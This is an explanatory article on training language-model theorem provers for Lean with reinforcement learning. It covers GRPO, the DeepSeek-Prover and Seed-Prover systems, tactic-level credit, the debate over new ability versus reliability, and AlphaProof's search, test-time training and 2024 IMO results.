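The formula for step 3 is:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

DeepSeek used groups of 32 proofs. Suppose one proof in a group succeeds and 31 fail. The mean reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The successful proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about 5.6, and each failed proof gets (0 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about −0.18. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the successful proof and slightly away from each failed one.

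| Successes out of 32 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 28 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 31 | 0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

So a rare success or failure affects training more than an expected one. If all 32 proofs fail or all 32 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

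Two safeguards keep the updates small, since one lucky proof with an advantage of 5.6 could otherwise distort the model. Clipping removes the incentive to raise or lower a proof's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. A penalty also limits how far the model drifts from its version at the start of training.

Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the extra computation of training a critic.

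How often does a group contain both successes and failures? If the model proves a statement with probability p in each attempt, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of 32:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a mixed group |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

A statement that the model proves once in 10,000 attempts would need over 300 groups, on average, before one gave the model anything to learn from. A statement that it proves 99% of the time is almost as wasteful as one that it proves 1% of the time, because only 28% of its groups contain both successes and failures.

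Lean's verdict is therefore useful only for statements near the limit of what the model can already prove. This makes premise 4, that a learner can gain from its practice problems, hard to satisfy. But training can move that limit. If it raises the model's chance of proving one kind of statement from 1% to 20%, the chance for harder statements of that kind may rise from 0.01% to 1%, which is high enough for the model to start learning from them.

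### DeepSeek-Prover V1.5

Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) added GRPO to the earlier recipe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. They first trained the model by imitation on about 9.6 million sequences of Lean code, many of which came from expert iteration. They then ran GRPO on only the statements that the resulting model could prove in some attempts but not in others, about 4,500 in total.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 also reports scores for the model after each training stage, which makes it the clearest case for measuring what reinforcement learning added. The second benchmark in the table, ProofNet, contains undergraduate textbook problems, 186 of them in its test half. All scores are pass@128.

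| Stage | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before imitation training | 29.7% | 9.7% |
| After imitation training | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| After GRPO | 51.6% | 18.2% |

GRPO added 1.2 points on miniF2F (about three problems) and 2.3 points on ProofNet (about four problems) on top of expert iteration. Imitation raised the scores far more, but it also relied on Lean's feedback, because Lean had selected the proofs that the model imitated.

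Other researchers have since tested the two published models and found a small but real improvement. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, measured a gain of 1.3 points on miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured a gain of 2.0 points with 128 attempts.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and subgoals

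A model that has almost no chance of proving a theorem in one go may still be able to prove it in pieces. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a general model, DeepSeek-V3, to plan each proof in ordinary language and write the plan as a Lean proof with gaps. A simple example is the theorem that 4 divides the square of any even number.

```
theorem square_of_even (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 := by
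  have h1 : ∃ k, n = 2 * k := by sorry
  have h2 : ∃ m, n ^ 2 = 4 * m := by sorry
  exact h2
```

Each `have` line introduces a subgoal, and each `sorry` marks a missing proof. The first subgoal is that n is twice some number k, and the second is that n² is four times some number m. The last line derives the theorem from the second subgoal. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to prove each subgoal as a separate theorem, and can assume the earlier subgoals. Once it has proved every subgoal, these proofs complete the proof of the original theorem.

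A rough calculation shows why it helps to prove the parts of a proof separately. Suppose a proof has four independent parts, and the prover has a 10% chance of getting each part right in one attempt. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 0.01%, so 32 attempts would almost certainly fail. If it makes 32 attempts at each part separately, it has a 97% chance of solving any one part and an 87% chance of solving all four.

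Ren and colleagues added the subgoals to expert iteration as extra, easier theorems. They also selected hard problems that the small prover could not solve whole but whose subgoals it had all solved, and joined the complete Lean proof of each problem to DeepSeek-V3's plan. This gave them a few hundred examples of a plan in ordinary language followed by the corresponding formal proof.

They trained a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, on these examples and on the proofs from expert iteration. Finally, they trained it with GRPO, using 256 statements per step that were hard but solvable for the model, with 32 attempted proofs of each. Each proof received a reward of 1 or 0. Early in training the model often ignored its own plan, so Ren and colleagues also penalised proofs that left out the planned subgoals. They found that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that needed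 many steps.

The finished model solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

V2 was a big advance on V1.5, but its main results don't include a score for the same model just before GRPO. Much of the improvement could have come from the larger model or from DeepSeek-V3's plans, and results on the miniF2F validation set support this possibility. During the preparation of the training data, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 220 of the 244 problems. The finished model solved only two of the remaining 24, with 8,192 attempts at each. These were the hardest problems in the set, but reinforcement learning had not taken the model much beyond what the earlier system could do by proving theorems in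 pieces.

### Seed-Prover

*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance prover that also splits a proof into pieces but chooses the pieces itself. It writes and proves lemmas, smaller theorems that serve as steps, before it tries the main theorem. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a failed attempt may still leave several proved lemmas for the next one to use.

The training gave a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not, and penalised the model for skipping the lemmas. ByteDance used VAPO, a variant of PPO that trains a critic, instead of GRPO. The critic estimates how well an attempt is going as the model writes it, so different parts of one proof can receive different advantages.

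The training problems were again near the limit of the model's ability. ByteDance dropped any problem that the model proved in more than a quarter of its attempts. When a problem was too hard, the model generated easier variants, which replaced it in the training set. The problems grew harder as training went on.

In July 2025 Seed-Prover produced complete proofs for four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) before the deadline, and for a fifth afterwards. A separate geometry program solved one of the five. Seed-Prover also solved 331 of 657 problems in PutnamBench, where the previous best prover had solved 86. Some of these results came from long searches in which the system proposed thousands of possible lemmas for the hardest problems and worked on them for days. The paper gives no score for the model before reinforcement learning.

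In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the next version, the model uses Lean as a tool while it works. It can submit one lemma instead of a whole proof, read the response, and decide what to do next. It can also search Mathlib for useful theorems and run small Python programs, for example to test a guess on some numbers. Lemmas that Lean has accepted stay available, so the model never has to write them again. The model can use these tools up to 28 times in one attempt. An attempt by Seed-Prover 1.5 therefore involves much more work than one by DeepSeek-Prover, so their pass@k scores are not comparable.

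The reward was +1 for a complete proof and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO, this would be equivalent to using 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the difference. VAPO does not normalize rewards within a group, so the choice can affect the size of the updates.

ByteDance removed problems that the model proved more than three times in a trial run, and those that it could not prove even with hints. It kept problems that the model could solve only after reading a summary of its earlier failures, then had the model practise solving them without the summary.

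Over about 1,000 training steps, the share of attempts on training problems that succeeded rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The score on 200 PutnamBench problems rose along with it, which matters because success on training problems can be misleading. The model's average number of tool uses fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

The trained model solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems without elaborate search, slightly more than Seed-Prover 1.0 had solved with far more computing power. It solved 57 of 100 algebra problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, compared with 35 for Seed-Prover 1.0. On 100 harder algebra problems, at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, it solved 10 and Seed-Prover 1.0 solved 9. These gains come partly from the new tools, so they do not measure the effect of reinforcement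 learning alone.

A success rate near 90% also means that most of the training problems are now too easy for the model to learn much from, so it needs harder ones to improve further.

The full Seed-Prover 1.5 system solved 88% of PutnamBench, with help from a second model that turns a proof in ordinary language into a Lean sketch with gaps. Lean alone could not provide the reward for training this second model. It can confirm that a sketch would prove the theorem if its gaps were filled, but a gap may contain a false lemma, or one as hard as the original theorem. ByteDance therefore also used language models, which can make mistakes, to judge whether the lemmas were true and whether they made the problem easier.

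### Error messages and credit for single tactics

A reward of 1 or 0 discards most of what Lean reports about a failed proof, including the position of each error, a message about it, and the remaining goals.

A prover can read this information and try again. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, built Lean's feedback into the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Training for Seed-Prover 1.0 likewise used prompts that contained error messages and failed attempts. ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover proved the second problem of the 2022 IMO with the equivalent of at most 256 complete proof attempts when it could revise each attempt after reading Lean's response. Without revision, it needed 8,192, at least 32 times as many, though this comparison covers a single problem. *Seed-Prover* reports that many of the revisions fixed errors in Lean syntax, while others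 changed the whole approach.

Lean's reports can also change the reward itself. GRPO gives every token in a failed proof the same advantage, even if the first 19 tactics were sound and only the 20th was wrong. Kim and Yun gave separate credit to each tactic:

- If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1.
- If the proof fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05.
- The tactic with the first error, and every tactic after it, scores −0.1.

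Tactics after the first error get the lower score even if Lean reports nothing wrong with them, because they build on a broken proof. The program subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic, usually its name. This worked better than spreading the credit over all the tactic's tokens, perhaps because the choice of tactic matters more than the details that follow.

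Kim and Yun tested the method on two existing provers with 7 billion parameters. The scores are pass@64.

| Prover and benchmark | Before | After ordinary GRPO | After GRPO with tactic credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with extra training, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with extra training, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

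The best result beats ordinary GRPO by 1.3 points, or about three problems. The other differences are one or two problems at most. The method requires almost nothing extra, since Lean already produces the information, but these differences are too small to show that it matters much.

In theory, tactic credit lets a model learn from a statement even when all 32 proofs fail, which ordinary GRPO can't do. Under Kim and Yun's formula, the tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1, so the model can learn to avoid the ones that cause errors. But these scores don't distinguish valid tactics that bring a proof closer to completion from those that lead nowhere, since Lean accepts both. This may be why tactic credit without the ordinary reward for a complete proof left STP-Lean's miniF2F score almost unchanged, at 56.8%.

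Kim and Yun also compared time limits for Lean. A limit of 5 seconds per proof gave the worst results because it rejected too many correct proofs. A limit of 15 seconds gave the best results overall and sometimes beat 30 seconds. They suggest that the 15-second limit pushed the model toward short, standard proofs, which worked better on these school and undergraduate problems.

### New ability or greater reliability

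When reinforcement learning raises a prover's score, the prover may have learned to prove theorems that were previously out of reach, or it may now prove in one attempt what it used to prove in one attempt out of fifty. The second kind of improvement matters less with Lean, because Lean can pick out the one correct proof among fifty, so sampling more attempts from the old model would give the same result.

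In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that current training mostly makes models better at problems they could already solve sometimes. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics in ordinary language, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one comparison on a mathematics benchmark, the original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The trained models could also no longer solve some problems that the originals solved rarely.

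A model with hundreds of attempts can guess a correct numerical answer, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems. Most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Their tests did not include Lean, where guessing would not have been an issue.

He and colleagues ran the experiment in Lean. They used GRPO to train the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from before its own reinforcement learning on about 9,600 statements, then tested it on 200 others of the same kind. The result matched Yue and colleagues' findings. GRPO helped a lot with up to 16 attempts per problem, but with several hundred attempts the trained model did worse than the original.

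Their explanation starts from the chance that a model proves a statement at least once in N attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2. If p was 50%, the score for one attempt rises by 10 points, but the score for 512 attempts was already almost 100% and can hardly improve. If p was 1 in 512, the score for one attempt hardly changes, but the score for 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore has to make rare proofs more common to improve the score for many attempts.

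GRPO was failing to do this. He and colleagues sorted the correct proofs in each group by how likely the original model was to write them. Training usually raised the probability of the common proofs but almost never raised that of the rarest. Nothing in the GRPO formula favours common proofs, so they suspect the bias is a side effect of how the parameter updates work.

They therefore changed the reward. A correct proof still earned up to 1, but the reward was reduced by up to a quarter, with larger reductions for proofs the model was more likely to write. In one pass through the 9,600 training statements, the original model solved 7,707 without any training, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065. The new reward also improved scores when the model had many attempts, but slightly lowered them when it had only one or two.

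So the loss of rare proofs comes at least partly from a flaw in a particular training method, and better methods can reduce it. Xin, Ren and colleagues had reported the opposite result for DeepSeek-Prover V1.5. Its scores improved for every number of attempts they tried, which they described as a genuine gain in basic ability. Tests of that model by He and colleagues support this up to 128 attempts. Both teams started from the same model and used GRPO, but their training statements and settings differed, and the outcome seems to depend on such details.

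The debate has continued in 2026. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is a middle position: reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before.

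The two sides may be closer than they look, because making each step more reliable can let a model prove new theorems. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will write the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now prove a theorem that it couldn't have proved before in any realistic number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training often doesn't produce this kind of gain, at least in ordinary language. Long Lean proofs would be a better place to look for it, since they have many steps.

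For a system meant to keep improving, losing rare proofs is a more practical worry than how to define new ability. When a model occasionally solves a hard problem, its attempts form a mixed group of successes and failures that it can learn from next. A model that concentrates on its most familiar proofs will score better at first but will later find fewer of these rare successes. DeepSeek and ByteDance both worked around the shortage by supplying easier problems (subgoals and variants) that the model could solve some of the time.

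## AlphaProof: search, disproof and training on a single problem

DeepSeek's provers mostly write a whole proof before Lean checks it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof submits one tactic at a time, receives the goals that remain to be proved, and can return to any earlier point and try another tactic. A model learns nothing from a theorem it never proves, so when AlphaProof can't prove a theorem, it generates variants, many of them easier, and trains on those until it can prove the original.

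Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 but gave few technical details. Hubert and colleagues supplied them in *Nature* in November 2025.

### Proving as a one-player game

The state of the game is the text that Lean displays partway through a proof, and a move is a tactic. The game ends when AlphaProof has a complete proof or runs out of computing budget.

Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a proof with 12 tactics scores −12 and the shortest proof scores best. The value of a state is the total reward still to come, which is the negative of the number of tactics left in the proof.

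When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof counts only the tactics in the longest branch. If one new goal needs 3 tactics and the other needs 10, it values the state at −10, although 13 tactics remain. Hubert and colleagues chose this over the more natural sum because it encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. For example, 12 remaining tactics are worth −6 when split into two parts of 6, but −11 when split into parts of 1 and 11.

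When a proof splits into several goals, AlphaProof treats each one as a separate problem and, while working on it, fills the others with a private placeholder that works like `sorry`. A placeholder left in a finished proof would hide a gap, so the ordinary Lean program rechecks every finished proof from the beginning, and another command confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

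Google DeepMind also changed Lean to handle millions of attempts. Compiling some common tactics to C code made them run up to six times as fast. A limit on the size of numbers stops tactics from starting calculations that would never finish in practice.

AlphaProof can also disprove a statement by proving its negation. For example, the claim that n² is greater than n for every whole number n is false, and its negation, that the claim fails for at least one n, is true because it fails for n = 1. Negating only the conclusion would give "n² is at most n for every whole number n", which is also false. To avoid this error, AlphaProof's software puts all the hypotheses back into a statement before negating it.

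### The network and the search

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as DeepSeek's small prover. It takes a state as input and produces a policy, which suggests tactics six at a time, and a value, which estimates how many tactics the proof still needs.

The search builds a tree with the original statement at the root. Every other node is a state that some sequence of tactics leads to. The search grows the tree by repeating three steps, and one round of them is called a simulation:

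1. Start at the root and keep following the tactic with the highest score until you reach a state that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Get six tactics for this state from the network and run them in Lean. Discard any that fail, and merge those that lead to the same state.
3. Take the network's value for the state and use it to update the estimates along the path back to the root.

The score in step 1 balances tactics that look good against tactics that the search has neglected:

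```
score = Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)
Q     = 0.99^(T − 1)
c     = 0.001 + log((N + 3201) / 3200)
```

- T is the estimated number of tactics left, counting this one. Q is therefore 1 for a tactic that would finish the proof and about 0.37 for one that starts a route of 100 tactics.
- N is how often the search has visited the state, and n is how often it has followed this tactic from there.
- p comes from the probability that the policy gives the tactic.
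- c controls how much neglected tactics benefit, and it grows as the search spends more time at the state.

Suppose the search has visited a state 1,000 times and has two possible tactics there, each with p = 0.5. Then c is about 0.273.

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated tactics left (T) | 10 | 20 |
| Times followed (n) | 960 | 40 |
| Q | 0.9135 | 0.8262 |
| Bonus for neglect | 0.0045 | 0.1053 |
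| Score | 0.9180 | 0.9315 |

The search follows B next, even though A looks like the shorter route. If B turns out to be as long as it looked, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A.

According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the search raises each policy probability to the power 1/200 before using it as p, which removes nearly all the differences. If the policy gives one tactic 1,000 times the probability of another, that tactic gets only about 3.5% more weight. The policy therefore affects the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree. After that, the search chooses among them mostly by their value estimates and visit counts.

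The network's first six suggestions for a state may not include the tactic that a proof needs. If the search keeps returning to that state, the network generates six more. With the published settings, this first happens after roughly 2,000 visits.

When a state has several goals, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so the formula uses 1 − Q in place of Q. This directs the search to the goal that looks hardest. It saves work when that goal is false or out of reach, because proving the easier ones would not complete the proof.

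AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any state in it. It never commits to a tactic because it has no opponent, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, has to commit to a move and wait for its opponent's reply.

### From human text to human proofs

Training began with about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. The network went through this material roughly 50 times, learning to predict missing text or the text that came next. The material excluded Lean code, so at this stage the network could not write a Lean proof.

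AlphaProof learned Lean from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there. Its policy learned to imitate the tactic, and its value function learned to predict how many steps remained in the human proof. This stage took only about 10 TPU-days.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which needed far more formal statements than people had ever written.

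### Translating a million problems

Google DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. Lean experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote similar reasoning for the other translations, which gave about 7,000 training examples.

AlphaProof helped produce the rest. The translator repeatedly translated problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and a version of AlphaProof running on little compute tried to prove each new statement equivalent to the trusted one. Successful translations were added to the training data, which raised the total to about 70,000 examples.

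This check can wrongly accept two statements that are about different things. One of Lean's standard axioms makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other, and any two true statements imply each other. If AlphaProof can prove both statements separately, it can therefore prove them equal. The low budget makes this less likely, because a weak prover can rarely settle a hard problem outright and is more likely to succeed when the two statements are similar.

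The finished translator made an average of 80 formal statements from each of the million problems, which improved the chance that at least one was right. Some problems, such as "find all n", ask for an answer, so the system collected plausible answers and built them into the statements.

To measure accuracy, about three Lean experts judged one translation of each of 100 competition problems. The translator got 60% of the 50 IMO problems right, and 64% of the 50 Putnam problems. Accuracy on the IMO problems depended heavily on the subject:

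| Subject | Correct translations of IMO problems |
| --- | --- |
| Algebra | 81.3% |
| Number theory | 76.9% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% |

These results came from the final translator and several filters. The system generated several candidate translations, took a vote among them, and used AlphaProof to look for quick proofs or disproofs that might reveal a mistake. Earlier translations in the training set were probably worse.

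The translation work took about 100,000 TPU-days over the course of the project, or nearly two minutes on one chip for each formal statement. The main reinforcement learning run took less, about 80,000 TPU-days.

### Choosing problems and learning from successes

A program called the matchmaker decided which statement AlphaProof should attempt next. It also decided at random, with equal chances, whether AlphaProof should try to prove the statement or disprove it. Each statement had a weight that depended on its record:

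| Record of the statement | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| New, or attempted fewer than 8 times | 1 |
| Solved in some recent attempts but not in others | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

A statement that AlphaProof proved only some of the time therefore had 1,000 times the weight of one it had mastered. The matchmaker never selected a disproved statement again, which removed many bad translations without anyone having to read them. It occasionally retried statements that AlphaProof had never solved, and gave them more computing time. An attempt started with 250 simulations, and each recent failure added 17%, up to a limit of 16,000.

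The network learned only from finished proofs and disproofs. The training program split each one into states and tactics and trained the policy to predict the tactics, so the policy learned by imitation, as in expert iteration. A tenth of the training data still came from Mathlib. The value function learned to predict how many more tactics each state needed. Since every example came from a finished proof or disproof, the value function was not trained directly to recognise dead ends.

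It is unclear how much the tree search contributed to this learning. Some readers suspected in 2024 that the comparison with AlphaZero was mostly branding. One participant in Wieser's thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), on the Lean community's chat forum, quoted Stanislas Polu, who had co-written an early paper on language models for theorem proving. Polu had never got better results from tree search than from sampling whole proofs and retraining, and bet that plain expert iteration would work just as well. Hubert and colleagues do not compare AlphaProof with a version trained that way, so their paper doesn't show whether he was right.

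Training improved the network a great deal. Over the main run, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of its training statements, until only a fraction remained undecided. It also improved on unseen problems. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations each, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

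When a long search fails, AlphaProof can turn to test-time reinforcement learning, which means training further on variants of the one problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 example pairs of a problem and a variant. For the theorem that 4 divides the square of every even number, suitable variants might be:

- a special case, that 4 divides the square of every multiple of 4
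- a step on the way, that every even number is twice some whole number
- an analogy, that 8 divides the cube of every even number

Other programs make systematic changes, for example by altering one hypothesis at a time. The system builds new variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. After removing duplicates and anything Lean can't parse, it is left with hundreds of thousands of variants of a single problem.

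A copy of the trained network then goes through the same reinforcement learning loop, but only on the variants and the original problem. It tries to prove or disprove them, learns from its successes, and stops when it has proved the original.

The variants are useful if the network can prove some of them and learn something from those proofs that helps with the original problem. They do not have to be true, interesting or faithful to anything, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of any of them. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice in *How to Solve It* to work on related, often simpler problems first.

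The researchers tested AlphaProof on three collections of problems. The first was the test half of miniF2F, in which they had corrected faulty statements. The second contained 258 past IMO problems. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, some of their formal statements came from Google's staff and others from existing Lean collections. The third contained 189 problems from PutnamBench that AlphaProof had not trained on.

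The IMO collection leaves out plane geometry. When Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked some basic notions from olympiad geometry, such as the incircle of a triangle, which made many geometry problems impractical even to state.

| Prover and computing per problem | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench, held-out problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
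| AlphaProof, search for 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search for 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training for 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, test-time training for 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest test-time training solved about 38 more IMO problems and 32 more Putnam problems than 12 TPU-hours of search per problem, but it used 1,000 times as much computing. On the 258 IMO problems alone, it would have taken about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main training run.

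The table does not separate the benefit of training on variants from the benefit of extra computing, because it has no result for 500 TPU-days of search alone. On the IMO problems, search gained about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing up to 12 TPU-hours, and the gain from there to the longest test-time training was about 5 points per tenfold increase. Search usually brings diminishing returns, so sustaining the rate of improvement over such a range is probably an achievement, but the numbers don't show that search alone would have stopped improving.

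Aristotle, a later prover from the company Harmonic, provides some separate evidence. It also retrains itself while working on a problem, using records of its searches on that problem and on related lemmas. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that this retraining let it solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same amount of search. That comparison leaves out the compute used for retraining.

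The gains varied by subject. These are the scores on past IMO problems:

| Subject | Search for 12 TPU-hours | Test-time training for 500 TPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 53.1% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 61.3% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 13.5% | 20.3% |

Combinatorics was also the subject in which the translator made the most mistakes, so AlphaProof may have had too few good problems to train on. Another explanation that fits the results is that combinatorics is awkward to work with in Lean, which would make both translating and proving harder.

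Newer provers have beaten these scores. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two of them solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

AlphaProof may have been trained on solutions to some old competition problems, because its first training stage included web text that could have discussed them in ordinary language. The 2024 IMO avoided this difficulty because Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the problems came out. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, agreed to mark the solutions by the official rules.

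Lean experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. The judges had said they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems, and human contestants also receive the questions translated into their own language. Comparing this to ordinary translation is a little generous, though, because Problem 5 was so hard to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

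In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. In principle, AlphaProof could therefore have started from their ordinary text.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Nobody gave AlphaProof the answers, and Kevin Buzzard wrote in the thread that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if someone had. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each problem, with the help of small Python programs, and the correct answer was always among them.

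AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to refute each candidate. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A guess that every whole number works, for example, fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is not a multiple of 2. The correct answer is the even whole numbers.

| Problem | Wrong answers refuted |
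| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 6 | 7% |

The low figure for problem 6 has a mathematical explanation. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the wording. The problem is about functions f that take fractions to fractions and satisfy at least one of two equations for every x and y:

```
f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)
```

Contestants have to find the smallest number c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every such function. The answer is 2. AlphaProof can refute the answer 1 by finding one function with two values. To refute the answer 5, it has to prove that no function has more than four values, and proving a limit for every function is the hard part of the problem. A quick search therefore couldn't rule out most of the wrong answers.

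AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning for each of the three problems it solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. Buzzard jokingly asked whether one can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem, and said the students would have solved far more with that much time.

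Both judges gave full marks to all four solutions, for a total of 28 points out of 42. The threshold for gold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The system scored no points on either combinatorics problem. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an analysis on the mathematics blog Lemmata, the team once thought AlphaProof might earn a single point on problem 3 by proving an intermediate result. They let it run for another day, but it made no progress.

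### What the solutions were like

Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. About a third of contestants got full marks on problem 5, which AlphaProof couldn't solve. A problem's difficulty for people was therefore a poor guide to whether AlphaProof could solve it.

The proofs help explain this. People usually solve problem 6 by first establishing general facts about f, for instance that it never takes the same value twice. The Lemmata analysis found nothing like this in AlphaProof's proof, which applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through a long list of cases. Lean makes such a proof easier to find because it keeps track of every case.

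In Problem 5, contestants have to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can safely cross a grid containing hidden monsters. A person can draw the grid and try out routes, but a Lean proof first needs a definition of a strategy that specifies what the snail should do after every possible discovery. Problem 3 is about a sequence in which each new number is how many times the previous number has appeared so far. In the human solutions that the analysis describes, the solver invents a diagram or some other way of organising the sequence.

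According to the analysis, AlphaProof solved the problems that rewarded persistence and failed on those that needed more creativity. Three solved problems are a small sample, and problem 2 fits the pattern less well. That problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. AlphaProof found the key idea, which is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1, and its argument was close to one of the official solutions. Gowers told Google DeepMind he was impressed that the program had found a "non-obvious construction", which was beyond what he thought was possible at the time.

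Even the proof of problem 2 contains some strange steps. Floris van Doorn, another participant in Wieser's thread, noticed that it begins with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. Induction normally proves a statement for all whole numbers, so there is no reason to use it for a single number. AlphaProof gives the whole substantive argument in the first case and then treats the second as trivial.

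The reward for short proofs does little to prevent this because it counts tactics. Extra symbols inside a tactic hardly reduce the reward, and one wasted tactic in a long proof reduces it only slightly. The search also stops at the first complete proof it finds, without looking for a shorter one.

### Limits

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few university groups could afford to train a system like AlphaProof. They also want a faster alternative to spending days on a single hard problem. Both limits come from the amount of computation required, so better methods and cheaper chips should ease them.

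A more basic limit is that AlphaProof only solves problems that someone has already stated. As Buzzard pointed out in the thread, a small and well-defined list of techniques is enough to solve every IMO problem. Research mathematicians also build theories, introducing new concepts and working out which ones are useful. AlphaProof can define a new object within a proof, but its training doesn't reward definitions that would help with other theorems, and it keeps no new definitions from one problem to the next.

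Test-time reinforcement learning doesn't change this. It may generate hundreds of thousands of new statements, but they are chosen for their connection to a single target problem. A variant that opened up a new subject would receive no more reward than a trivial one with a proof of the same length. Hubert and colleagues say that how to give AI a sense of mathematical taste, interest or beauty is an open research question.

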